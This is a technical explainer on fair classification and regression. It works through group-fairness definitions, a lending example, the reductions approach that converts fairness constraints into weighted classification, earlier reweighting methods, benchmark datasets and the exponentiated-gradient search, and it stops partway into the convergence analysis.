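# Reductions and convex penalties for fair classification and regression

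## Group fairness as a constrained learning problem

Algorithmic fairness is the part of machine learning that studies how predictive models treat different kinds of people and how to change models that treat some of them worse. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals act on such predictions. A model trained on past records reproduces past disadvantage as readily as any other pattern in the data. In work on group fairness, researchers choose a statistic, such as the share of applicants a model approves or its average error, compute it separately for each group defined by a protected attribute like race or sex, and limit how much it may differ between groups.

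Two families of training methods start from the same constrained learning problem and limit disparity, the measured violation of the chosen fairness definition. Reductions turn the problem into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some examples have more weight than others. Convex methods add a penalty or constraint to the training objective in a form that standard optimisers can handle.

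### A lending example

A bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Each past applicant supplies a triple $(X, A, Y)$. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of this example in which the features $X$ contain demographics, income, payment history and loan amount, and the protected attribute $A$ is race. The label $Y$ here is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if they default. Deleting race from $X$ does little to make the predictions fair, because remaining features such as zip code often correlate with race.

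A yes/no model $h$ maps $X$ to 1 (approve) or 0 (refuse). A real-valued model $f$ maps $X$ to a score between 0 and 1. The loss $\ell(Y, f(X))$ measures how wrong one prediction is. For yes/no models it is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and for scores it is often the squared difference from the label $Y$. Ordinary training searches a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as linear rules or decision trees, for the one with the lowest average loss.

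Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, $a$ and $b$, and the trained model produces these decisions:

| | Group $a$ | Group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 28 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 12 | 12 |
| All approved | 60 | 40 |

The model makes 24 mistakes in each group, so its error rate is 24% in both. It therefore treats the groups alike in terms of overall accuracy.

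### Fairness of yes/no decisions

Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For a yes/no model this means equal selection rates:

$$P[h(X)=1 \mid A=a] = P[h(X)=1] \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

The bank approves 60% of group $a$ and 40% of group $b$, a gap of 20 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure the distance between each group's rate and the overall rate, which here is 50%, so they would report 10 points for the same model. Disparities published under different conventions therefore can't be compared directly. The "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines is a looser form of parity that requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The bank fails this test because group $b$'s approval rate is 67% of group $a$'s.

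Parity has two well-known flaws. When repayment rates differ between groups, it rules out even a perfect predictor, which would approve 60 people in group $a$ and 40 in group $b$. It also permits careless selection in one group. The bank could approve exactly the 60 repayers in group $a$ and 60 people drawn at random from group $b$, about 36 of whom would default.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds as a remedy. It compares people who share the same true label:

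$$P[h(X)=1 \mid A=a, Y=y] = P[h(X)=1 \mid Y=y] \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y \in \{0,1\}.$$

Among applicants who would repay, the bank approves 80% in group $a$ (48 of 60) and 70% in group $b$ (28 of 40). Among those who would default, it approves 30% in group $a$ and 20% in group $b$. Both comparisons favour group $a$ by 10 percentage points. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is a much-discussed real case. According to ProPublica figures cited in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Oneto and Chiappa, 2020), its false positive rate was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, while its false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, at 28.0% compared with 47.7% for white defendants.

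A model cannot in general satisfy both definitions. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, show why with a short calculation. If equalized odds holds, every group has the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), and then

$$\text{gap in selection rates} = \text{gap in base rates} \times (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}),$$

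where the base rate is the share of a group whose label is 1. Let the bank approve 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. It now approves 56 people in group $a$ and 44 in group $b$, and the 12-point gap equals $0.2 \times 0.6$. The gap closes only if the groups repay at the same rate or if the model approves defaulters as often as repayers, in which case it is useless.

The choice between demographic parity and equalized odds depends largely on how far one trusts the labels. Equalized odds treats $Y$ as the truth, so a model that reproduces biased labels perfectly will satisfy it. Oneto and Chiappa raise this objection about COMPAS, where recorded reoffending depends partly on where police patrol. Equalizing error rates against that record does not remove the influence of policing. If the labels are sound, the argument favors equalized odds, because demographic parity would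 require a bank to ignore real differences in repayment.

### Fairness of scores

Many institutions want a score and leave the final decision to a person. For real-valued predictions, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, define demographic parity by comparing whole distributions:

$$P[f(X) \ge z \mid A=a] = P[f(X) \ge z] \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and every } z \in [0,1].$$

Equivalently, the cumulative distribution of scores is the same in every group. Whatever cut-off the bank later picks, the selection rates will match.

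Requiring scores to have the same distribution in every group is much stronger than requiring equal approval rates at one cut-off. Suppose half of group $a$ scores 0.4 and half 0.6, while half of group $b$ scores 0.2 and half 0.8. At a cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves half of each group. At 0.7 it approves nobody from group $a$ and half of group $b$, and at 0.3 it approves everyone from $a$ and half of $b$. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is 0.5. *Fair Regression* limits departures from parity using the same distance, but measured between each group and the whole population. For these two equal-sized groups, that distance is 0.25.

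Both groups in this example have an average score of 0.5. They therefore satisfy a weaker condition, often called mean parity:

$$\big|\,E[f(X) \mid A=a] - E[f(X) \mid A=b]\,\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Mean parity is far easier to optimise, and it may be enough when the score is itself the outcome, such as a wage or a credit limit, and the concern is average treatment. It guarantees little once somebody applies a cut-off to the score. Oneto and Chiappa criticise most of the field's methods for constraining averages or other summaries but not the shapes of the distributions.

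Bounded group loss concerns the quality of predictions and places no condition on their level. It sets a ceiling $\zeta$ on the average loss in each group:

$$E[\ell(Y, f(X)) \mid A=a] \le \zeta \quad \text{for every } a.$$

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.08 in group $a$ and 0.20 in group $b$. It fails a ceiling of 0.15, but a replacement with losses of 0.09 and 0.15 passes, although the groups still differ. A rule requiring equal losses would reject the replacement, and the bank could comply by making its predictions for group $a$ worse until that group's loss also reached 0.15. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu prefer a ceiling for this reason. They also point out that if no available model meets the ceiling for group $b$, the bank needs more data on that group or more informative features for it.

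### The constrained problem and convexity

All of these definitions fit one template:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; E[\ell(Y, f(X))] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{disparity}(f) \le \varepsilon.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is a policy choice. When it is zero, the fairness definition must hold exactly, and when it is large enough, the constraint has no effect. For bounded group loss, the ceiling $\zeta$ likewise sets how strict the constraint is. In practice the bank has only a sample of past applicants, so it replaces the expectations with averages over that sample.

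How hard the problem is depends on convexity. A function $g$ of a model's parameters $\theta$ is convex if, for any two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$g(t\theta + (1-t)\theta') \le t\,g(\theta) + (1-t)\,g(\theta').$$

The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. When the loss and the disparity are both convex, any weighted average of two models that satisfy the fairness constraint also satisfies it, and any local minimum is a global one. An algorithm that keeps lowering the loss within the constraint will therefore find the best model. Squared loss and logistic loss are convex for linear models.

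Selection rates lack this property because they count threshold crossings. Suppose the cut-off for the four scores above is the parameter to learn. Parity holds at 0.1, where the bank approves everybody, and at 0.5, where it approves half of each group. Halfway between, at 0.3, the gap is 50 points, so the set of fair cut-offs is not convex. A second problem is that moving the cut-off from 0.45 to 0.55 changes nobody's decision, so the measured disparity is flat there and gives the optimiser no direction. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, identified both problems for the ratio of selection rates. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, still judge the exact constraint impractical for many applications and substitute group averages. Equalized odds has the same problems because it counts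 threshold crossings within each label.

Group averages are easier to constrain. For a linear score $f(x) = \theta^\top x$, the difference between group means is $\theta^\top(\bar{x}_a - \bar{x}_b)$, where $\bar{x}_a$ and $\bar{x}_b$ are the groups' average features. This difference is linear in $\theta$, so its absolute value is convex. Bounded group loss is also convex whenever the loss is. For a neural network, these convexity results don't hold in the weights, but a limit on group averages is still convex in the predictions. Troxell and colleagues use this property.

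One response to the counting problem is to replace the count with a surrogate, an easier function that stands in for it. The convex family does this, and *Fairness-aware Classification* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018) does it for the difference in selection rates. Reductions keep the true count and let the bank draw a model at random for each prediction, which makes every selection rate linear in the probabilities of drawing each model.

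### Prices and frontiers

A constraint can also be written as a term in the objective. The Lagrangian of the problem is $\text{loss}(f) + \lambda\,(\text{disparity}(f) - \varepsilon)$, where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the amount added per unit of excess disparity. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the bank's model has an error of 0.24 and a gap of 0.20, and an alternative has an error of 0.27 and a gap of 0.05. The alternative's Lagrangian is 0.27 for any $\lambda$. The bank's model has a lower value, 0.255, at $\lambda = 0.1$, but a higher one, 0.315, at $\lambda = 0.5$. A constrained method fixes $\varepsilon$ and searches for the $\lambda$ that enforces it, whereas a penalty method fixes $\lambda$ in advance, minimises $\text{loss}(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}(f)$, and accepts whatever disparity results. In a convex problem the two forms are interchangeable under mild conditions,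 and Zafar and colleagues note that their constraints can be moved into the objective in this way.

Varying $\varepsilon$ or $\lambda$ traces the accuracy-fairness frontier, the set of models for which no available alternative is at least as good on both counts and better on one. A third model with an error of 0.28 and a gap of 0.12 would lie off the bank's frontier, because the alternative above has both a lower error and a smaller gap. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, characterise the frontier over all conceivable decision rules, including rules that differ by group. For a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the frontier applies a separate cut-off per group to the estimated probability that $Y = 1$. Under demographic parity the rule approves people above their group's cut-off, while under some other measures the best rule approves those below it. The frontier's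 position depends on the population, the decision-maker's payoffs and the fairness measure, and no training technique can produce a model beyond it. The frontier also matters legally, since a discrimination case may depend on whether the defendant could have met the same goal with less inequality. A real bank, however, has a limited model class and a finite sample, and *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies how to estimate frontier models from such samples.

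Fairness definitions differ greatly in how much they reduce profit. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and, under one assumption about the cost of a default, compared each lending rule's profit with the maximum. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equal opportunity relaxes equalized odds by requiring equal approval rates only among creditworthy applicants.

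A developer can intervene before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting or relabelling examples. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that models trained this way often still had substantial disparity. Post-processing adjusts only the trained model's outputs, typically with a cut-off for each group, which requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of decision. Reductions and convex penalties both act during training, so they need the protected attribute in the training data but can do without it afterwards. Troxell and colleagues criticise these methods because surrogates and soft penalties do not guarantee that the constraint holds.

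### The recurring datasets

Experiments in this literature use a few public datasets. The sizes below come from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021), except for ACSIncome, which Ding, Hardt and colleagues built from the 2018 American Community Survey in *Retiring Adult* (2021).

| Dataset | Records | Target | Usual protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
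| Adult | 48,842 | Income above 50,000 dollars | Sex |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | Reoffending within two years | Race |
| Law School | 20,798 | Passing the bar exam; grade average in regression | Race |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crimes per 100,000 residents | Race (makeup of the community) |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Sex |
| ACSIncome | 1,664,500 | Income above 50,000 dollars | Race or sex |

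Papers can use different data under the same dataset name. Le Quy and colleagues keep 6,172 COMPAS records after cleaning, *Reranking individuals* (2024) uses 5,278, and Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues report 7,918, so disparities from two papers on COMPAS may describe different people. The full Dutch census file has 189,725 records. The usual 60,420 remain after researchers drop minors, according to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a review of the field.

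Adult calls for particular caution because more than 300 fairness papers had used it by 2021. Its records date from 1994, when an income of 50,000 dollars was at the 76th percentile overall but at the 88th among Black Americans and the 89th among women. Almost everyone in those groups has the label 0, which makes them easy to predict. A plain logistic regression is right for 85% of all records and for 92.7% of women. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with the original incomes and moved the cut-off. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near 25,000 dollars than with one near 50,000, so when a method loses almost no accuracy on Adult, the cut-off may be the reason. They also found that the effect of the same fairness method on ACSIncome varied greatly between American states.

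## From fairness constraints to weighted classification

If a bank assigns a penalty to every violation of a fairness definition, then approving or refusing any particular applicant carries a known penalty. Finding the model with the lowest total penalty is then a weighted classification problem, and Agarwal and colleagues base their reduction for yes/no decisions on this fact. They write the fairness definition as a set of linear inequalities, attach a multiplier to each, and group together the terms that depend on each applicant's prediction.

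### Fairness definitions as linear inequalities

The inequalities constrain conditional averages of the form

$$\mu_j(h) = E[\,g_j(X, A, Y, h(X)) \mid \mathcal{E}_j\,],$$

where $g_j$ is a quantity between 0 and 1 and the event $\mathcal{E}_j$ picks out the people to average over. For demographic parity, $g_j$ is just the decision $h(X)$. Averaging it over group $a$, over group $b$ and over everybody gives the selection rates $\mu_a$, $\mu_b$ and $\mu_\star$. Parity then takes the form $M\mu(h) \le c$:

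$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\-1&0&1\\0&1&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\mu_a\\ \mu_b\\ \mu_\star\end{pmatrix}\le\begin{pmatrix}c\\c\\c\\c\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each group has two rows because its rate may be too high or too low. With the lending example's selection rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, the left-hand side is $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$. If $c = 0.05$, the bank violates the first and last inequalities because it approves group $a$ too often and group $b$ too rarely. Each row compares a group with the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can reach twice the bound the user sets. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of documentation sheets for bias mitigation methods, warns of this.

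Equalized odds has the same form, but the averages run over people who share both a group and a label. With two groups and two labels there are eight rows, and equal opportunity keeps only the four for people whose true label is 1. A user can also combine the rows of several definitions, but the method's guarantees are vacuous if the definitions contradict one another.

The event $\mathcal{E}_j$ must not depend on the classifier. This condition excludes predictive parity, under which the same share of *approved* applicants must repay in every group:

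$$P[Y = 1 \mid h(X) = 1, A = a] = P[Y = 1 \mid h(X) = 1] \quad \text{for every } a.$$

The bank fails this test too, since 80% of the people it approves in group $a$ repay (48 of 60) but only 70% in group $b$ (28 of 40). This repayment rate is not linear in the model, because the set of people being averaged over changes with the model. Suppose a second model approves only 10 people from group $a$, of whom 5 repay. If the bank picks one of the two models by a coin toss for each applicant, the repayment rate among approved people in group $a$ is 53/70, or about 76%. If the rate were linear, it would be the average of the two models' rates, which is 65%. Calibration is nonlinear for the same reason, because it compares people who received the same score.

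Predictive parity is a condition on a ratio of two linear functions of $h$, and *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) handles it in that form. If the required value of the ratio is fixed in advance, the constraint becomes linear. For example, requiring at least 75% of approved applicants in group $a$ to repay is equivalent to $E[h(X)(Y - 0.75) \mid A = a] \ge 0$. Parity requires the ratio to be equal across groups but doesn't fix its value, so an algorithm has to search over that value as well. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) covers predictive parity with a different reduction, which turns the general problem into a family of problems with convex constraints.

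### The cost of each prediction

Take $n$ training examples and let $p_a$ be the share that belongs to group $a$. With a multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ for each row $k$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(h, \lambda) = \widehat{\text{err}}(h) + \sum_k \lambda_k \big[(M\hat\mu(h))_k - \hat c_k\big],$$

where hats mark quantities that the bank computes from the sample. Under demographic parity, the two rows for group $a$ contain the same difference with opposite signs. Only the net multiplier $\lambda_a = \lambda_{(a,+)} - \lambda_{(a,-)}$ therefore matters. It is positive when the search is pushing group $a$'s selection rate down and negative when it is pushing the rate up. The Lagrangian becomes

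$$L(h, \lambda) = \widehat{\text{err}}(h) + \sum_a \lambda_a\big[\hat\mu_a(h) - \hat\mu_\star(h)\big] - \text{constant}.$$

The selection rates are themselves sums over applicants:

$$\hat\mu_a(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i = a\}}{p_a}\,h(X_i), \qquad \hat\mu_\star(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h(X_i).$$

Each applicant belongs to exactly one group, so substituting these sums gives

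$$L(h, \lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\mathbf{1}\{h(X_i) \ne Y_i\} + \delta_{A_i}\,h(X_i)\Big] - \text{constant}, \qquad \delta_a = \frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - \sum_{a'}\lambda_{a'}.$$

Setting $h(X_i)$ to 0 and then to 1 inside the brackets gives the cost of each prediction:

$$C_i^0 = \mathbf{1}\{Y_i \ne 0\}, \qquad C_i^1 = \mathbf{1}\{Y_i \ne 1\} + \delta_{A_i}.$$

Refusing an applicant has a loss of 1 if they would have repaid and 0 otherwise, as in ordinary training. Approving an applicant has a loss of 1 if they default and 0 otherwise, plus an adjustment that depends only on their group. The multiplier is divided by $p_a$ because one approval raises a small group's selection rate more than a large group's. The sum is subtracted because every approval also raises the overall rate.

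For equalized odds the adjustment depends on the label as well:

$$\delta_{(a,y)} = \frac{\lambda_{(a,y)}}{p_{(a,y)}} - \sum_{a'}\frac{\lambda_{(a',y)}}{p_{(\star,y)}},$$

where $p_{(a,y)}$ is the share of examples with group $a$ and label $y$, and $p_{(\star,y)}$ is the share with label $y$. The derivation also works for other measures of error. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as on a missed repayer can charge 1 for approving a defaulter and 0.25 for refusing a repayer.

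### Weights and labels

Most learning software accepts one label and one weight per example and has no place for two costs. The conversion is exact. Let the new label $\tilde Y_i$ be the cheaper prediction and the weight $W_i = |C_i^0 - C_i^1|$ be the cost difference. Then for either prediction,

$$h(X_i)\,C_i^1 + (1 - h(X_i))\,C_i^0 = \min(C_i^0, C_i^1) + W_i\,\mathbf{1}\{h(X_i) \ne \tilde Y_i\}.$$

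No model can avoid the minimum, so minimising total cost is the same as minimising weighted error on the new labels.

Suppose now that group $a$ supplies 60% of the training data and group $b$ 40%, with net multipliers of 0.12 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. The adjustments are

$$\delta_a = \frac{0.12}{0.6} - 0.12 = 0.08, \qquad \delta_b = \frac{0}{0.4} - 0.12 = -0.12.$$

The cost assigned to approval is 0.08 higher in group $a$ and 0.12 lower in group $b$. If the multiplier for $a$ rises to 1.2, these adjustments grow tenfold, to 0.8 and −1.2.

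| Group, true label | Cost of 0 | Cost of 1 at 0.12 | New label, weight | Cost of 1 at 1.2 | New label, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, repays | 1 | 0.08 | 1, 0.92 | 0.80 | 1, 0.20 |
| $a$, defaults | 0 | 1.08 | 0, 1.08 | 1.80 | 0, 1.80 |
| $b$, repays | 1 | −0.12 | 1, 1.12 | −1.20 | 1, 2.20 |
| $b$, defaults | 0 | 0.88 | 0, 0.88 | −0.20 | **1**, 0.20 |

At 0.12 every label stays the same and the weights shift slightly. At 1.2 the fairness credit for approving someone in group $b$ exceeds the classification loss for approving someone who defaulted, so the conversion relabels people in group $b$ who defaulted as positives with a weight of 0.2.

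The weights change decisions by moving the cut-offs. If a model can use group membership and is flexible enough, it should approve an applicant with repayment probability $q$ when $(1 - q) + \delta_a < q$, that is, when $q > (1 + \delta_a)/2$. The usual cut-off of 0.5 becomes 0.54 in group $a$ and 0.44 in group $b$. With the larger multiplier, the cut-offs are 0.9 and −0.1, so the model approves everybody in group $b$.

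A model that cannot see the protected attribute has to use a single rule for everyone. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, state the optimal rule for this case. With the multiplier at 0.12, it approves an applicant with features $x$ when

$$P[Y=1 \mid x] > 0.5 + 0.1\,\big(P[A = a \mid x] - 0.6\big).$$

An applicant with a 90% chance of belonging to group $a$, given their zip code and job history, faces a cut-off of 0.53, whichever group they belong to. The reduction therefore still works when the attribute is hidden from the model, but some members of group $b$ then face the stricter standard because they resemble group $a$.

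Under equalized odds, the weights can differ between groups for one label and stay at 1 for the other. In the original lending example, with 100 applicants per group, repayers from group $a$ are 30% of all applicants and repayers from group $b$ are 20%. A multiplier of 0.06 on the approval rate of group $a$'s repayers, with all others at zero, again gives adjustments of 0.08 for group $a$ and −0.12 for group $b$. Repayers therefore receive weights of 0.92 in group $a$ and 1.12 in group $b$, while defaulters keep a weight of 1.

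### The classification oracle

The algorithm that solves the weighted problem is the oracle. It receives features, labels and weights, and it must return the model in its class with the lowest weighted error, which is the sum of the weights $W_i$ over all the examples where the model's prediction differs from the new label $\tilde Y_i$.

The protected attribute and the fairness definition affect this problem only through $W_i$ and $\tilde Y_i$, which a wrapper program computes beforehand. Switching from demographic parity to equalized odds changes the wrapper but not the learner. Only the wrapper needs each training example's group.

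Fairlearn, an open-source Python package, implements the reduction. According to its *Mitigation* page, the base learner only needs to be able to fit a model with sample weights and make predictions. Fairlearn calls `fit(X, y, sample_weight)` and `predict(X)`, which many standard learners already support. The wrapper also finds the multipliers, using the exponentiated-gradient search that the next section describes.

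Learning algorithms rarely minimise weighted error in practice, because a count of mistakes is as hard to optimise as a count of approvals. Agarwal and colleagues used weighted logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees from a standard library in their experiments. Logistic regression minimises $\sum_i W_i \log(1 + e^{-s_i f(X_i)})$, where $s_i$ is 1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one, and $f$ is a real-valued score whose sign gives the prediction. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - s_i f(X_i))$. *Mind the Gap* (2023), which applies the same conversion to policies that encourage people to take up a service or treatment, also replaces weighted error with logistic loss.

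With a sufficiently rich model class and enough data, this substitution does no harm. For an applicant from group $a$ with repayment probability $q$ and weights 0.92 and 1.08, the best logistic score is positive exactly when $0.92q > 1.08(1 - q)$, which again gives a cut-off of 0.54. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) bounds the excess cost when the optimiser stops short of the minimum. The bound is proportional to the remaining excess loss for hinge loss but to its square root for logistic loss, so reducing the excess logistic loss to a quarter only halves the bound.

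A restricted class such as linear rules has no such protection. Suppose a one-parameter model scores applicants as $\theta x$, and ten applicants all repay. Nine have $x = 1$ and one has $x = -20$. Any positive $\theta$ classifies nine of them correctly, but hinge loss penalises the error on the extreme case so heavily that its minimum is at $\theta = -0.05$, where the model gets nine wrong and one right. Logistic loss also picks a negative $\theta$. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) proves more generally that minimising a convex loss can fail to find an accurate linear rule even when one exists. If some linear rule separates all but a fraction $\nu$ of examples by a clear margin, and scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the hinge minimiser's error is below $(B + 1)\nu$. With $\nu$ at 1% and $B$ at 9, that is 10%. No other convex loss improves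 on this guarantee by more than a factor of two.

The reduction's guarantees assume an exact oracle, so for linear models they do not strictly cover what the software does. However, the approximation affects only the choice of model. The wrapper still measures disparity by counting the returned model's actual decisions on the training data, and a weak oracle shows up as lower accuracy or a disparity that does not fall.

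The conversion to weights should also come before the convex loss, because a negative weight can leave the objective without a minimum. If defaulters in group $b$ kept their original label at the larger multiplier, their weight would be $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$, and the term $-0.2\log(1 + e^{f(X_i)})$ would decrease without bound as the score grew. Relabelling them gives $0.2\log(1 + e^{-f(X_i)})$, which is convex and never negative. Song and colleagues analyse an objective that skips the conversion and adds a fairness term linear in the score to the logistic loss. They prove that it yields the optimal decisions when the multiplier is below a limit set by the data, and that it has no minimum when the multiplier is above that limit. For a model that sees the group, even the mild setting in the worked example would exceed the limit if anyone in group $a$ had a repayment probability below 4% or anyone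 in group $b$ had one above 94%. In a simulation with a limit of 1.18, excess risk stayed small below that value and rose steeply above it.

### Earlier reweighting and relabelling

Changing weights and labels to make a classifier fairer was not new in 2018. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed both as one-off corrections to the training data. Their reweighting method gives each example the weight

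$$W(a, y) = \frac{P[A = a]\,P[Y = y]}{P[A = a, Y = y]},$$

which is the frequency its group and label would have together if they were independent, divided by their actual frequency. In their example, a firm hired four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants. Hired women receive a weight of 1.5, rejected women 0.67, hired men 0.75 and rejected men 2. In the weighted data, 60% of each group has a positive label.

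These weights target demographic parity, but the reduction for demographic parity cannot produce them. Unless it relabels somebody, its weights for positives and negatives in a group add up to 2, as 0.92 and 1.08 do, whereas the women's weights here add up to 2.17 and the men's to 2.75. Agarwal and colleagues note that the reduction for equalized odds can reproduce them, because it adjusts each label separately. It does so exactly with adjustments of −0.5 for hired women, 0.25 for hired men, −0.33 for rejected women, and 1 for rejected men.

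The larger difference is that Kamiran and Calders compute their weights once, from the labels, before any model exists. Balanced training data does not guarantee balanced predictions. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) makes this point about all constraints on training weights, calling them a "reweighting surrogate" for fairness. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured how far reweighting falls short on 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels. When 13.5% of one group and 10% of the other had the outcome, reweighting cut the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. About half the gap remained because the weights correct for the difference in the groups' overall outcome rates, which is only 0.34 in log-odds, whereas the simulation gave people with identical features a difference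 of 0.7 in log-odds depending on their group.

Ionescu and colleagues also found that small groups suffer more of the harm. When the group with the higher rate made up 20% of the data, the share of its true cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. The overall rate lies close to the larger group's rate, so pulling both groups' rates towards it moves the smaller group's rate further. The reduction has a similar asymmetry under demographic parity. With two groups, its adjustments satisfy $p_a\delta_a + p_b\delta_b = 0$, so the 40% group in the worked example gets the larger change.

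Kamiran and Calders' relabelling method, which they call massaging, trains a model to rank everyone, then relabels the highest-ranked negatives in the disadvantaged group as positive and the same number of the lowest-ranked positives in the other group as negative. Among the ten job applicants, one swap is enough. The rejected woman with the highest score becomes a positive, and the hired man with the lowest score becomes a negative. The reduction instead relabels every defaulter in group $b$ but gives their new labels a weight of only 0.2, and it does not try to keep the number of positives constant.

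Experimental results differ on which correction works better. Kamiran and Calders found that massaging (relabelling) gave better combinations of accuracy and parity than reweighting on Adult. Agarwal and colleagues, using different learners, found that relabelled models were often off the accuracy-fairness frontier, while reweighted models were on it despite their remaining disparity. Neither correction involves measuring the trained model's disparity and retraining with different weights. The reduction does this repeatedly, by changing the multipliers after each call to the oracle.

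## The exponentiated-gradient search, its guarantees and its first tests

For any set of multipliers, one call to the oracle finds the best model, but the bank does not know in advance which multipliers to use. If they are too small, the model stays unfair, and if they are too large, it approves everybody in one group, as happened with a multiplier of 1.2 in the earlier example. Agarwal and colleagues find suitable values by treating the constrained problem as a game between two players.

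### A game over multipliers

A learner chooses $Q$, a probability distribution over models, and an opponent chooses the multipliers $\lambda$. The learner tries to minimize the Lagrangian $L(Q, \lambda)$, in which the error and the selection rates are now averages over the models in $Q$, and the opponent tries to maximize it. The learner therefore prefers accurate models that satisfy the constraints, while the opponent puts high multipliers on violated constraints.

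If the multipliers were unbounded, the opponent could make the penalty for even a tiny violation arbitrarily large, and the learner would have to satisfy every constraint. An algorithm needs finite numbers, so Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a bound $B$. The opponent's best reply to a given $Q$ is then to set every multiplier to zero if all the constraints hold, and otherwise to put all of $B$ on the most violated one. A learner who expects this reply minimises the error plus $B$ times the largest violation. With $B = 10$, one percentage point of excess disparity adds as much to this objective as ten percentage points of error.

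Because the payment is linear in both $Q$ and $\lambda$, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The algorithm looks for an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than a small amount $\nu$ this way.

### The algorithm step by step

The search keeps a score $\theta_k$ for each constraint, starting at zero. Round $t$ has four steps:

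1. Convert the scores into multipliers: $\lambda_{t,k} = B\,e^{\theta_k} \big/ \big(1 + \sum_{k'} e^{\theta_{k'}}\big)$.
2. Compute the costs that these multipliers imply and call the oracle, which returns a model $h_t$.
3. Form the averages. $\hat Q_t$ draws each of the models $h_1, \dots, h_t$ with probability $1/t$, and $\hat\lambda_t$ is the mean of the multipliers so far.
4. Compute how much each player could gain by departing from these averages. If neither gain exceeds $\nu$, return $\hat Q_t$. Otherwise add $\eta\,[(M\hat\mu(h_t))_k - \hat c_k]$ to each score, where $\eta$ is the step size, and start the next round.

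Adding to a score multiplies its exponential, so the multiplier of a violated constraint grows by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. The 1 in the denominator acts as a dummy constraint whose score is always zero. When the models satisfy every real constraint, the real scores fall and the dummy takes a larger share of $B$, so the multipliers can shrink towards zero.

In the lending example, with 100 applicants per group, let $B$ be 10 and the tolerance $\hat c_k$ be 0.01. Demographic parity has four constraints here, all with a score of zero in the first round, so each multiplier is $10/5 = 2$. Each group has one multiplier pushing its selection rate down and an equal one pushing it up. These cancel, so the oracle receives an ordinary unweighted problem, and the first model is always the unconstrained one. Here it approves 60% of group $a$ and 40% of group $b$, and the four constraint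 values minus the tolerance are 0.09, −0.11, −0.11 and 0.09.

The stopping test comes next. The learner's loss is currently $0.24 + 2 \times (-0.04) = 0.16$, and the learner cannot lower it, since the oracle has just returned the best reply to these multipliers. The opponent could raise it to $0.24 + 10 \times 0.09 = 1.14$ by moving all 10 units to a violated constraint. That increase of 0.98 is far above any sensible $\nu$, so the search continues. The update raises the scores of the two violated constraints and lowers the other two. In round two, each approval therefore adds slightly more to the learner's loss in group $a$, and slightly less in group $b$, than in round one.

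The stopping test needs its own oracle call from the second round on, because the learner's best response to the averaged multipliers may be a model that the search has not yet trained.

### How many rounds the search may need

Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues bounds the larger of the two possible gains after $t$ rounds:

$$\nu_t \le \frac{B \ln(|\mathcal{K}| + 1)}{\eta t} + \eta\rho^2 B.$$

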